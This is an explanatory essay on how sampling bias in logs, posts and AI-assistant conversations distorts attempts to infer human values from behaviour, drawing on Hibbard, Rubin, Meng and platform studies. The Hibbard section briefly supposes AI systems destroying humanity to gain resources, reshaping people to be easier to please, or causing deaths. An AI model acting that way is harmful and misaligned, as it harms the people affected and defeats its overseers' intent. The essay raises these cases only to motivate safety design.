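# Sampling bias in recorded human behaviour as evidence about human values

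## What a learner that only observes can take from a record of behaviour

Sampling bias is the error that arises when some members of a population are more likely than others to enter a sample, and someone treats the sample as representative. It is most familiar from opinion polls, but recorded human behaviour raises the same problem on a larger scale. People buy, search, argue, pray and look after their parents, and only some of these acts leave a trace in a log, a post or a message. A machine that tries to infer people's values from those traces relies on a sample that nobody collected for that purpose.

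An observing learner is a machine that infers people's values from a record of their behaviour but cannot question them or run experiments on them. The record is all the logs, posts, messages and other traces available to the learner. The target population is the people whose values it should estimate. The recording process is everything that determines whether a given act by a given person leaves an entry in the record. Each person and each act has an inclusion probability, which is the chance of being recorded, and these probabilities can differ greatly.

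### Hibbard's two-stage design

The case for a learner that only observes began with a concern about safety. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Bill Hibbard considered AI systems far more capable than people and looked for a way to give one a goal that would not lead it to harm anyone. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal is to compute pi, and which might destroy humanity to remove threats to itself and gain computing resources. People are bad at writing down their values, which makes it hard to apply the obvious remedy of writing those values into the goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard's book expanding the design, describes experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes handed them the photograph they had turned down, and many of the men happily explained why they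 had preferred it.

Hibbard took his alternative from machine translation, where programs that followed linguists' rules translated poorly and programs that learned statistically from large samples of real language use did better. Perhaps a machine could learn values the same way. But Hibbard saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because learning human values requires powerful AI, and an AI must already know those values to be safe.

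Hibbard avoids the problem by splitting the system in two. The first agent observes the world but does not act on it. From a history h of everything it has seen, it picks the program q that maximises P(h | q)·ρ(q), where P(h | q) is the probability that the program would have produced that history and ρ(q) is a prior probability that favours short programs. This program is a model of the world, including people, and the agent's only task is to report it. Hibbard gives a short proof that the agent will report accurately. The history is complete before the agent computes anything, so nothing it reports could alter the history and raise its score.

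A second agent then uses the model of each person to rate, between 0 and 1, every future it might bring about. It averages the ratings, giving extra weight to raising low ones, and chooses actions to increase that average. The ratings come from models of people as they are at the start, so the agent gains nothing by altering people to make them easier to please.

Hibbard's first agent has far better data than any real archive. An accurate model has to cover how people respond to actions, but the first agent may not act, so many surrogate agents act in its place. Each surrogate talks with only one person and never with another surrogate, which keeps it from forming a picture of society. The first agent watches these conversations, as well as people's interactions with one another and with physical objects, for as long as its designers choose. Hibbard calls the scheme very intrusive. The designers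 also explicitly list the humans whose values will count.

Hibbard's designers could use a list of people to tell whose behaviour was absent. A found record has no such list, so someone who downloads ten million posts does not know who never posted. The chapter *Observing Behavior* in *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik's textbook on social research in the digital age, describes observational data roughly as whatever comes from watching a social system without talking to people or changing their surroundings. Much of it is a by-product of business or government, and Salganik warns that somebody designed every such source for some purpose. Twitter set out to serve its users and make a profit, and it did not carefully sample those users. The General Social Survey, an American opinion survey, does sample carefully because it exists for research.

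### Reading values from choices

Hibbard derives human values by questioning the people in his model, while another line of research infers them from people's choices. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) compared his design with three principles from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the last of which makes human behaviour the ultimate source of information about human preferences. He considered it a weakness of his 2012 paper that it had not referred to the research on inferring values from choices.

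To get from behaviour to preferences, a learner needs a rule that connects them. The usual one is the logistic choice rule:

P(a) ∝ exp(βu(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that a person picks option a, u(a) is the option's utility, a number that rises with how much the person wants it, and β measures how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the option with the highest utility. If someone values tea one unit more than coffee, they choose tea 73% of the time when β = 1 and about 95% of the time when β = 3. To infer utilities, the learner counts the choices and takes the logarithm of the odds, which gives β times the difference in utility. The choices determine only that product, so the learner can't distinguish strong preferences followed erratically from mild preferences followed reliably. It also can't detect a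 constant added to every utility, because the choice probabilities stay the same.

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea from single choices to sequences of acts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a numerical statement of the machine's goal, and the machine searches for behaviour that maximises reward. In the inverse problem, the learner observes which situations a person was in and what they did, assumes a model of how acts lead to new situations, and looks for a reward function that would have made those acts likely. In the common probabilistic version, u(a) becomes the total reward the person can expect from an act and everything that follows it, so an hour spent on a visa form can count as evidence of wanting the journey. The learner tries out a reward function, computes the probability of each recorded act, and adjusts the function to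 raise the product of these probabilities. Many functions usually fit equally well (one that gives the same reward for everything makes any behaviour optimal), so designers add further assumptions to choose among them.

That product includes only recorded acts, so unless someone builds in a correction, the learner treats the mix of acts in the record as the mix of acts in life.

### From a value to an entry in the record

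Several things have to happen before a person's values show up as data. The person enters a situation that offers some options and rules out others, and then acts. A device, a platform or a bystander with a phone records the act or misses it. If the act is recorded, someone then keeps the record, deletes it or restricts access to it. *Observing Behavior* gives tax data and search queries as examples of data that governments and companies restrict, and a learner without access can't learn from them.

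People and their situations determine which acts occur in the first place, and some people produce far more entries than others. Capture and retention then filter the acts that did occur. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the filter:

p(act | recorded) = p(act) · P(recorded | act) / P(recorded)

P(act | recorded) is the share of one kind of act among recorded acts, which the learner can find by counting. The learner needs to estimate P(act), the share of that kind of act in life. P(recorded | act) is the chance that an act of that kind is recorded, and P(recorded) is the average of that chance over all acts. If every kind of act has the same chance of being recorded, these two are equal, and the record has the right proportions however small a part of life it holds.

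Suppose that 100 of 1,000 disagreements become quarrels and the other 900 end calmly. If people describe 20% of the quarrels online but only 1% of the calm disagreements, a quarrel is 20 times as likely to be posted. There will be 20 posts about quarrels and 9 about calm disagreements, so quarrels make up 69% of the posts even though they are only 10% of the disagreements. If people posted a tenth as often about both kinds, the share would still be 69%, because the ratio between the two posting rates would be the same.

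The logistic rule turns this into an error about values. If we treat the quarrel as a choice, which it often is not, and set β to 1, the real-life odds of quarrelling of 1 to 9 put its utility about 2.2 units below that of staying calm. The odds in the record are 20 to 9, which put it 0.8 units above. Any learner that ignores the recording process will add this shift of 3.0 units, the natural logarithm of 20, to the apparent utility of quarrelling, and so infer that people who mostly prefer to stay calm prefer to quarrel.

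Retention can have the opposite effect. If moderators delete half of the posted quarrels and no calm posts, the ratio of inclusion probabilities falls from 20 to 10, and quarrels make up 53% of what remains. A learner that arrives after the deletions would see the same 53% if 53% of disagreements became quarrels and people posted every disagreement. Whether it can tell these two cases apart depends on what it may assume about the recording process. A quantity is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it.

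### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians' vocabulary for gaps of this kind starts with *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which sets out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to be missing.

Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when pure chance decides what goes missing. Despite the name, data are missing at random (MAR) when their absence depends only on things that somebody measured. They are missing not at random (MNAR) when their absence depends on the unseen quantity itself, even after the analyst has allowed for everything measured. Stef van Buuren's introductory text *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the terms with a weighing scale. A scale whose batteries run out loses readings completely at random. A scale that fails more often on soft surfaces than on hard ones loses them at random, provided someone noted the surface.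 A scale that fails more often under heavy objects loses them not at random, because the chance of losing a reading depends on the missing weight itself.

Whether a record of disagreements can be corrected depends on what determines which ones are posted. Suppose younger people post more of their disagreements than older people do, but within each age group a quarrel is no more likely to be posted than a calm exchange. An analyst who knows the ages can then correct the record by weighting it by age. In the worked example, however, posting depends on whether there was a quarrel. The learner cannot make the same kind of correction, because it cannot tell which of the 971 unposted disagreements were quarrels.

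Data about values are prone to the harder case, in which the thing being measured affects whether it gets recorded. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of an opinion survey to which people with weaker opinions respond less often, although strength of opinion is part of what such a survey is meant to measure. Posting, reviewing and complaining are also voluntary, and the people who do them probably differ from those who don't in how much they care.

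Rubin's definition is more exact than the plain-language one, and later writers have not always kept to it. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, illustrate it with two measurements on each of two cases. The full data would read 10, 3, 4, 2, but the 3 is missing. The data are missing at random, in Rubin's sense, if the analyst's model of the missingness gives this pattern of gaps the same probability whatever number stood in place of the 3. Most later writers require the condition to hold for every pattern of gaps and every set of values that could have arisen, which is closer to the plain-language definition. Both definitions set conditions on a model that the analyst proposes, and the observed data generally cannot confirm that model because the values needed to test it are missing.

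Under Rubin's result, an analyst using Bayesian or likelihood methods (including the probabilistic form of inverse reinforcement learning) may ignore the missingness process if two conditions hold. The data must be missing at random, and the parameter of the missingness process must be "distinct" from the parameter of interest, which roughly means that learning one tells the analyst nothing about the other. Someone who prizes privacy lives differently from other people and also leaves fewer traces, so the same value shapes both what they do and how much of it is recorded. I don't expect either condition to hold for most records of behaviour.

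The missing list creates a further difficulty. Seaman and colleagues mark every value that could have entered the data as observed or missing, and they point out that the observed values cannot be interpreted without these markers. A survey team that draws households from a register has the markers, because it knows which households did not respond. A collection of posts has no such markers, so the learner in the example, with its 29 posts, cannot tell that there were 1,000 disagreements rather than 35.

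### Whose values

Whether a record of behaviour is good enough depends on the question and the population it is about. The record has gaps only relative to a population, and the data can't determine which population to choose. *Observing Behavior* describes how John Snow studied the London cholera outbreak of 1853–54 by comparing the customers of two water companies. Customers of the company that drew sewage-tainted water were 10 times as likely to die of cholera, which was strong evidence about the cause. The same data would have been a poor guide to how common cholera was in London, because the companies' customers were not a representative sample of Londoners.

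When a record of behaviour is used to learn about human values, the choice of whose values to learn is partly moral. A complete set of one platform's posts may cover that platform's active users very well but be a badly skewed sample of the country, or of everyone a future AI system would affect. Studying the posts cannot settle which of these groups ought to count.

In his book, Hibbard had to decide who belongs on the list of people whose values the agent learns. Young children are not competent to rate futures, so the agent uses models of their parents or guardians instead. Newcomers, including beings created by novel means, could join the list by a consensus of its current members. A person whom the model predicts to be dead stays on the list with a rating of zero, because dropping the dead could lead the agent to bring about the deaths of people who are hard to please. Hibbard also wants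 the agent to relearn values periodically, and asks whether anyone would want today's world run on the prejudices of past centuries. The target population is therefore people as they are at a particular time, and an archive that reaches back twenty years contains many people who have since changed their minds.

How much weight to give each person is another decision. In Hibbard's scheme, each person contributes a rating between 0 and 1, which he likens to "one person, one vote". A learner that pools a record without adjusting the weights counts each post equally, so people who post more have more influence.

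Other designers could defend different lists and weights. But someone has to choose a population before anyone can judge whether the record gives the wrong p(act), because p(act) has no true value without a population.

### Why the learner cannot ask

Researchers can often collect missing data, for instance with a survey, and this is the first remedy *Observing Behavior* lists for incomplete records. It also suggests inferring people's missing traits from what is known about others, and linking several records. A learner that only observes can do some inferring and linking, but it cannot run a survey, or offer people an option they have never had and see whether they take it.

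For data missing not at random, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends finding more data on the causes of the missingness, or running what-if analyses to see how much the answer changes. A learner that only observes may find some data on causes, since a platform might publish the number of posts its moderators delete, but it is unlikely to find a log of the calm disagreements that nobody thought worth mentioning. It can always run what-if analyses, and in the quarrel example the answer changes a lot. Suppose 69% of posted disagreements are quarrels. Quarrels then make up 31% of all disagreements if people are 5 times as likely to post a quarrel as a calm disagreement, 10% if the factor is 20, and 4% if it is 50. The posts alone give no reason to prefer one factor to another.

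Hibbard's second agent is no exception, even though it constantly asks questions, because it questions models of people. If the first agent fitted those models to a skewed history, their answers will have the same skew, and asking more questions won't correct it. Only the surrogates question real people. Without them, the first agent can only observe what is in the record. Hibbard's safety proof still holds, because the history is finished before the agent begins and the agent cannot tamper with it. For the same reason, the agent cannot add missing entries.

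## Who is in the record, and why its size does not help

A learner that cannot add entries to the record has to work with the people already in it. Three filters determine who those people are and how much of the record each one fills. Some people have no access to the medium because they own no suitable device, cannot afford the service or have never heard of it. Many people with access never produce anything that could enter the record. Those who take part produce very different amounts.

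The effects of these filters multiply. Suppose young people are twice as likely as old people to have access to a forum, twice as likely to post if they have access, and write three times as many posts if they post at all. No single gap is larger than threefold, but the young will have 12 times as many posts per head in the record.

### From American adults to TikTok videos

The filters are easiest to see when researchers start with people and then look for their posts. Bestvater (2024), in *How U.S. Adults Use TikTok*, did this for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew recruits its survey panel by random sampling, in recent years from home addresses, and gives a tablet and an internet connection to members who have none. In August 2023, 2,745 members said they used TikTok, and Pew asked them for their usernames. Of the 996 who agreed, 869 gave a valid one, and Bestvater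 looked up what those accounts had posted.

About a third of American adults use TikTok. Of those users, 52% had posted at least one video, but only 40% had one that the public could see. Someone who downloads every public video made by American adults will therefore have videos from about 13% of them. The median person in that 13% had only six public videos. The most active quarter of users, about 8% of American adults, made 98% of the public videos.

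The filters also select for different things. Age strongly affects who uses TikTok but has much less effect on which users post. Among adults under 35, 56% use the platform, and 52% of those users had posted, the same as the average for all users. Bestvater also found no significant differences in posting by gender, party or education, but the margins of error for these groups were 7 to 11 points, so he could have missed modest differences.

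Posters look like a fair cross-section of users in age, gender and education, but they differ in how they use the platform. The median poster followed 246 accounts and the median non-poster 63, and 17% of posters called their video feed extremely interesting, against 11% of non-posters. A comparison limited to those three traits would miss this difference in enthusiasm, which is closer to a difference in values than any of them.

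Pew's figures on posting describe only the 32% of surveyed users who provided a working username. Bestvater weighted these volunteers to resemble all the users in the survey on 13 characteristics, including how interesting they found their feed. But people who never post may be less willing to share a username than otherwise similar people who post every day, and Pew could not check this without seeing the accounts of people who refused. The stated margin of error of 5.8 points covers only chance error, so the share of users who have posted could be off by more than that. The concentration of output, though, is so extreme that a moderate error would hardly change it.

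People who never post may still appear in other records. TikTok's own log of what each user watches would include the 48% who had posted nothing. So different records miss different people, even when they come from the same platform.

### Counting posts and counting persons

Suppose a learner wants to know what share of a forum's users favour some policy. Let v be 1 for a user who favours it and 0 for one who does not, and let m be the number of posts the user has written. To count persons, the learner averages v over users. To count posts, it averages v over posts, which gives each user a weight of m. The two averages differ by

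average over posts − average over persons = Cov(m, v) / m̄

Here m̄ is the average number of posts per user. Cov(m, v) is the covariance between a user's number of posts and their opinion, which is positive if people who favour the policy tend to post more than people who oppose it. If the number of posts is unrelated to opinion, the covariance is zero and the two averages are equal, even if some users post far more than others.

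Whether to average over posts or over people depends on the question. A moderator who wants to know what readers will come across should average over posts. A designer who follows Hibbard's "one person, one vote" should average over people, and will get the wrong answer from the average over posts whenever the covariance is not zero.

*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) shows how unequal the weights can be. It uses data on Reddit, a large discussion site, that Kumar and colleagues had collected for an earlier study. Over 18 months, 3.1% of active accounts posted at least one severely toxic comment, and those accounts wrote 33.3% of all content on the site, most of it presumably not toxic. On average, an account in this group wrote about 16 times as much as an account outside it, so a learner that weights every comment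 equally would give it about 16 times the weight.

If, for example, 80% of the small group favour a policy and 30% of everyone else do, counting accounts puts support at 32% and counting comments puts it at 47%. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem if it fits one reward function to everybody, because the product it maximises has one factor for each recorded act, so an account with 160 comments supplies 160 factors. If we treat each comment as a choice for or against the policy and set β to 1 in the logistic rule, the apparent utility of the policy relative to its absence rises from −0.77 when accounts are weighted equally to −0.13, close to indifference, when comments are.

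The Reddit figures do not show that people who write a lot have unusual values. An account needed only one severely toxic comment to be counted in the 3.1%, and people who write more have more chances to post one. If every comment had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being toxic, an account with 10 comments would have a 0.1% chance of being counted, and an account with 1,000 comments would have a 9.5% chance. Heavy commenters would be overrepresented in the 3.1% without being more toxic per comment than anyone else, and counting comments would give the right rate of toxicity. To find out whether the covariance is zero, researchers would need to know the values of people who write little, and the record contains little about them.

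The size of the group also depends on the threshold the researchers choose. Google's Perspective, the classifier behind the Reddit figures, estimates what share of people would find a comment severely toxic. 3.1% of accounts posted something that scored at least 0.9. That share rises to 13.9% at a threshold of 0.8 and 33.1% at 0.5. Lee and colleagues do not give the larger groups' share of all content, so the factor of 16 applies only to the 0.9 threshold.

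People who read social media also seem to confuse the number of posts with the number of people posting. In three surveys of 1,090 Americans, Lee and colleagues asked what share of Reddit accounts had posted severely toxic comments, and the average guess was about 41%. In the first survey, participants also estimated that these accounts produced 38% of the site's content, not far from the true 33.3%, but they thought that 38% of accounts were responsible. In the second survey, participants were good at telling which sample comments the classifier had marked as toxic, so a misunderstanding of the definition does not explain the error. Lee and colleagues suggest that people see roughly the expected volume of toxic content but attribute it to far more users than write it.

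If the record shows which account wrote each post, a learner can avoid this mistake by giving every account the same total weight. This comes closer to counting people, although some people have several accounts and some accounts belong to organisations or programs. The estimate becomes noisier because it depends more on accounts with only two or three posts. It also still excludes people with no posts, because there is nothing to weight.

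Collecting data for longer does little to reduce the dominance of heavy users. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper (2015), in *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?*, analysed almost every tweet from March to May 2009, when Twitter had 42 million accounts. Over that period, 71% of accounts tweeted nothing, and half of the tweets came from just 2.4% of active accounts, or 0.7% of all accounts. In a single week, 5.8% of active accounts wrote half of the tweets. As the period grew from one week to three months, the number of active accounts tripled, but the number that wrote half of the tweets rose only from about 232,000 to 294,000.

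The top group of Twitter accounts also stayed largely the same. Of the accounts in it during one week of May 2009, 83% were still in it when the researchers extended the period to three weeks. Twitter has changed a great deal since then, but Pew's TikTok figures from 2023 show a similar concentration.

### Who writes to AI assistants

Conversations with AI assistants are a newer kind of record, and the companies that hold them publish some information about their users. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations with ChatGPT, which then had 700 million weekly users. According to the World Bank, the service had reached roughly 10% of the world's adults within 32 months of its launch, so even a complete log of its conversations would have left out about nine adults in ten.

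The study covers consumer plans, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT only through an employer's account. The researchers also excluded logged-out users, users who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages. These exclusions have good reasons, but people who delete conversations or opt out of training probably care more than others about privacy, so a learner that used the remaining conversations to estimate how much people value privacy would have data missing not at random. A company that respects the opt-out will have the same gap in its training data.

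Quartz reported that users aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages in the log, counting only messages from users who had given their age. Their share of all users may be smaller, because they may send more messages each or be more willing to state their age.

The balance between men and women shifted quickly. About 80% of weekly users in early 2023 had typically male names (Harvard Gazette, 2025). By OpenAI's figures, users with typically feminine names made up 37% of those with classifiable names in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) still breaks down use by masculine and feminine names, with data up to September 2026, and excludes messages from users whose names are typical of neither. A learner that compared the logs of 2023 with those of 2025 could see users' apparent values change because different people were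 writing, even if no individual had changed their mind.

Country and income strongly affect access to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use Claude, compares each country's share of use with its share of the working-age population. In the September 2025 edition, this measure correlated strongly with income. According to Anthropic, India had the second-largest share of use in November 2025, at 5.8%, though more than a sixth of the world's people live there.

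The fifth edition of the series appeared in March 2026. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, the report drew on 1 million conversations from one week in February. Some came from Anthropic's own website and app, and others came through the interface that developers use to connect their software to Claude, which may not involve a person typing. The report also found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded in their conversations more often than newer users, even when the analysts compared similar tasks in the same country. Practice could explain this, but it could also be that people whom Claude didn't suit stopped using it within six months. In that case, the records of long-standing users over-represent people who like working this way.

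In a random sample of conversations, as in these studies, heavy users count for more. Public datasets add another filter. The researchers who built WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, offered people free access to the chatbot in return for permission to collect their chats. This offer would have attracted people who wanted free access and did not mind strangers reading what they wrote.

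### What a large record is worth

A record with hundreds of millions of entries can still be inaccurate because of how those entries were selected. Random errors average out as a sample grows, but errors from selection need not. Meng (2018) showed this in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, using an identity that takes only a few lines to derive.

Take a population of N people. Let X be the quantity we want to average, for instance 1 for someone who favours a policy and 0 for someone who doesn't. Let R be 1 for a person who is in the record and 0 for a person who is not, and let f be the share of the population in the record, which is the average of R. The average of X within the record is the sum of R·X divided by the sum of R. Dividing both sums by N turns this into mean(RX)/f. The error is the difference between this and the true average:

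error = mean(RX)/f − mean(X) = [mean(RX) − f·mean(X)]/f = Cov(R, X)/f

This has the same form as the difference between counting posts and counting persons, with R in place of m. A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a quantity that is 1 for a share f of people and 0 for the rest is √(f(1−f)). Substituting these gives Meng's identity:

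error = ρ · √((1−f)/f) · σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the record and X. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. It is positive if people with high values of X are more likely to be in the record, and negative if they are less likely. The middle term depends only on coverage and is zero when the record includes everyone. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of X in the population, which measures how much people differ. It is zero if everyone agrees and at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question.

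The identity is exact for any record because its derivation uses only algebra, but it requires the recorded values to be true. If people misreport their opinions, or behave differently because someone is watching, that adds a separate error.

Meng applied the identity to polling before the American presidential election of 2016. There were about 231 million eligible voters, and he supposed that researchers had answers from 1% of them, or 2.3 million people. If exactly half of the voters support a candidate, but only 0.95% of supporters answer compared with 1.05% of everyone else, the candidate's support in the record is 47.5% instead of 50%. The gap of a tenth of a percentage point in response rates corresponds to a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting the candidate and answering. The identity gives an error of the same size, since 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 is about 0.025, or 2.5 percentage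 points.

A simple random sample of k people has an average squared error of about σ²/k when the population is large. Setting this equal to the squared error of the record and solving for k gives the number of randomly chosen people who would be as informative:

k = f / ((1−f)ρ²)

With f = 0.01 and ρ = 0.005, k is 404, so the 2.3 million answers give an estimate about as accurate as 400 random ones would. Meng estimated the correlation, ρ, by comparing reported support for Donald Trump in a large online election study with the actual vote.

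The usual formula for a margin of error assumes random sampling, and for 2.3 million answers it gives less than a tenth of a percentage point. An analyst who relied on it would be almost certain that the candidate was well short of half. Meng describes this as a paradox in which more data makes us surer of a wrong conclusion.

Doubling the size of the record may not reduce the error. If 1.9% of supporters and 2.1% of the others answer, there are twice as many answers, but the candidate still gets 47.5%. The record covers a larger share of the population, which alone would reduce the error, but the correlation has also risen to about 0.007, which cancels the gain. As with the posted quarrels, the result depends only on the ratio of the inclusion probabilities. More data reduces the error when it comes from people the record under-represented, or when the record approaches the whole population.

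A correlation of 0.005 is negligible in a small population but not in a large one. Under random sampling, chance alone produces correlations of around 1/√N, where N is the population size. For a town of 10,000 people that is 0.01, twice the correlation in question. A 1% sample of the town is 100 people, and its random error is about 5 percentage points, compared with the 2.5 points that the selection adds. For 231 million people, chance produces correlations of about 0.00007, and 0.005 is 76 times as large. The selection error in a 1% sample is still 2.5 points, but the random error is much smaller, so the analyst no longer sees a wide margin of error that might have prompted caution.

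Large records are sometimes better than small careful ones, though. Meng compares an administrative dataset that covers 80% of the population with a survey that contacts a random 1% and gets replies from 60% of them. The administrative data give the more accurate average unless their data defect correlation is more than about 26 times that of the survey. If they cover 50%, the factor falls to 13. The advantage comes from the share of the population covered, and few records of behaviour cover close to half of the people whose values a designer might care about.

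Suppose a log counts each user once and contains a tenth of the world's adults, roughly the share ChatGPT had reached. If the correlation between using the assistant and holding some value were 0.05, the log would estimate how common that value is about as accurately as a random sample of 44 adults. With a correlation of 0.005, it would match a random sample of about 4,400. A learner cannot find the correlation from the log, because the log contains only users. Meng could work out the correlation for Trump's supporters only because the election later showed the actual vote.

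Unequal output increases the error, because counting posts weights people by the number they have written. Meng extended the identity to weighted averages. The correlation is then between X and a person's weight, with a weight of zero for anyone outside the record, and the middle term becomes √((1−f+CV²)/f). CV is the standard deviation of the weights within the record divided by their mean. For the Reddit accounts, it is at least 1.7, even if we ignore differences in output within the toxic group and within the rest. If CV is 1.7 and the record covers a small part of the population, a correlation of a given size produces about twice the error it would if every account counted equally.

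### Large surveys of vaccine uptake

The 2021 vaccination campaign in the United States allowed an unusually direct test of survey accuracy, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared these counts with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

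| Survey | Responses | Recruitment | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | households with a known email address or mobile number | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | panel drawn from postal addresses | 4.2 points |

The CDC's counts could also be wrong, but an error of 5% in either direction would not change how the three surveys rank by accuracy. Their errors would be 14 to 20 points, 11 to 17 points, and 1 to 7 points. In April 2021 the Facebook survey's quarter of a million weekly responses were less informative than 10 random ones. Its reported margins of error were too small to see on a graph, while the wider intervals of the Axios–Ipsos poll contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

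The surveys' recruitment methods differed in who could take part and who did. The Census Bureau could invite only the households on its master list for which it had an email address or mobile number, about 81% of them. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none. One wave in March included 21 of these members, about 2% of respondents by simple count and 1% of the final sample by the researchers' calculation. Excluding them raised the estimate of vaccine uptake by half a percentage point.

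Education also contributed. People with no schooling beyond high school were 39% of American adults but 21% of the Facebook sample, even after weighting, and all three surveys found lower vaccination rates among people without a four-year degree. Education cannot be the whole explanation, because the Household Pulse weighted its sample by education and race and still overestimated uptake by more than 10 points in late May.

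Being small does not protect a sample from bias. Bradley and colleagues found that two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the CDC's figure. They attribute the Axios–Ipsos poll's accuracy to its careful recruitment.

Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani (2021) defended the Facebook survey in *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an earlier draft of the paper. They argued that analysts should judge a survey by its intended uses, and that this one performed well for those uses. The survey's organisers had said it was meant for comparisons between places, periods and groups, and had advised caution with its estimates of overall levels. If a survey overstates uptake by the same amount every week, its week-to-week changes will still be right.

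The error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Its ranking of the states matched the CDC's poorly at first but improved, with a rank correlation of 0.31 in March and 0.78 in May.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that the data defect correlation, ρ, does not allow for measurement error, such as respondents misreporting their own vaccination. In the published version, Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that they calculate ρ from the total error, which includes wrong answers, so ρ is no longer strictly a correlation between vaccination and responding. Some of the 17 points may therefore come from what people said rather than from who answered. For a learner estimating how many people hold a value, the error is 17 points either way, but reaching the missing people would reduce only the part due to who answered.

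## Which situations and options the record covers

A record that included every member of the target population and weighted them equally could still mislead a learner about their values, because it would hold only part of each person's life. It may leave out whole settings, such as the family kitchen. It may include a choice but not the other options the person had. It may also lack something the person knew at the time, such as the blood pressure of the patient a doctor was treating.

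### Settings that nobody logs

People behave differently in different settings, so the mix of settings in a log affects the values that a learner infers from it. Let w be the share of a person's acts that take place in a given setting, q the share of their logged acts that come from it, and v the share of acts in that setting that show some trait, say patience. Adding up over all settings gives

patience in the log − patience in life = Σ (q − w) · v

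The difference is zero for someone who is equally patient in every setting, because the w's and the q's each add up to 1. For anyone else, it depends on which settings are over-represented in the log. If a setting never enters the log, the learner does not know its v, and the uncertainty can be large. For example, if a log covers 2% of someone's acts and 80% of the logged acts are patient, the patient share of all their acts could be anything from 1.6% to 99.6%.

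Logs of conversations with AI assistants are narrow in this way. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week of February 2025. A small Claude model kept the 308,210 (44%) in which a good reply called for judgement rather than facts. A larger Claude model then listed the values in each conversation, using labels of one to four words such as "intellectual honesty".

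The study is mainly about Claude's values. Huang and colleagues counted a value on Claude's side whenever it seemed to guide a reply, even if Claude never mentioned it. They found 3,307 different values, and only 1.4% of the conversations had none. On the user's side they counted only values that people stated outright, partly to protect privacy, and 54.9% of the conversations had none. (Others do start from the user's side: Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, study how people react when an AI extracts their values from casual chats and explains them back.)

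Claude's replies are a poor substitute for the missing user values. "Helpfulness" was the most common value in them, and it appeared mostly in conversations where the user had stated no value. Even when Claude supported a value the user had expressed, the two expressed the same value only about 20% of the time.

Claude's values also changed with the task. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in conversations about the ethics of technology. Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a shorter account of the study, compares this to how people may stress different values with their grandparents than with their friends.

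The values that users stated were tied to tasks too. The most common was "authenticity", in 3.8% of the conversations, and it came up most often when users were writing marketing content, writing fiction or preparing career materials. Someone who wants an advertisement to sound authentic may not care much about authenticity in a friend. To illustrate the method, Huang and colleagues ran it on a public conversation in which a user asked for shorter product titles for plastic vegetables and fake pudding cakes. The model listed the user's values as clarity, conciseness and efficiency. That list fairly describes what the user wanted from a product title, but a learner that treated it as a description of the person would go far beyond the evidence.

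How often users express values depends heavily on what they are doing. Under a looser definition that also counted values users strongly implied, 70.3% of conversations about software development contained none, compared with 12.1% of those about creative writing. If a group of users behaved at these rates, and 90% of their logged conversations were about software and the rest were creative writing, 36% of the conversations would contain user values. If the proportions were reversed, 82% would, even though the users and their behaviour within each task were the same.

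Something similar probably happened when Huang and colleagues compared Claude models. Only 19.1% of conversations with Claude 3 Opus had no user values, against 35.7% in the main sample, which they suggest is because people used Opus more for value-laden writing. The much smaller gaps within single tasks support this explanation, at 8.0% against 12.1% for creative writing and 63.4% against 70.3% for software.

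The study can therefore show which values people state when they ask Claude for a particular kind of help. Reviewers agreed with the model's list of user values in 94% of cases, but they checked only 80 conversations, all of which users had chosen to submit as feedback. The filter for judgement removed evidence that a learner could use. Its instructions list whether someone needs a visa for Japan as an example of a purely factual topic, but a person who asks that probably wants to go to Japan.

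A learner with records from only one setting has to make assumptions about how people behave in others. People keep some settings unrecorded for privacy, and may behave quite differently in them. Where several settings are recorded, researchers can follow the same people across them and measure how much of their behaviour stays the same.

### The same players in two games

Chen, Bisberg and colleagues (2026), in *Change is Hard*, did this with 4,830 people who had each played at least 50 ranked matches of two online games, League of Legends and Teamfight Tactics. Riot Games makes both, and players use the same account for each. In League of Legends, two teams of five fight each other. Players choose a character before the match and must keep it, which favours people who master a few characters. In Teamfight Tactics, eight players compete individually with pieces that the game offers partly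 at random, which favours people who can change their plans.

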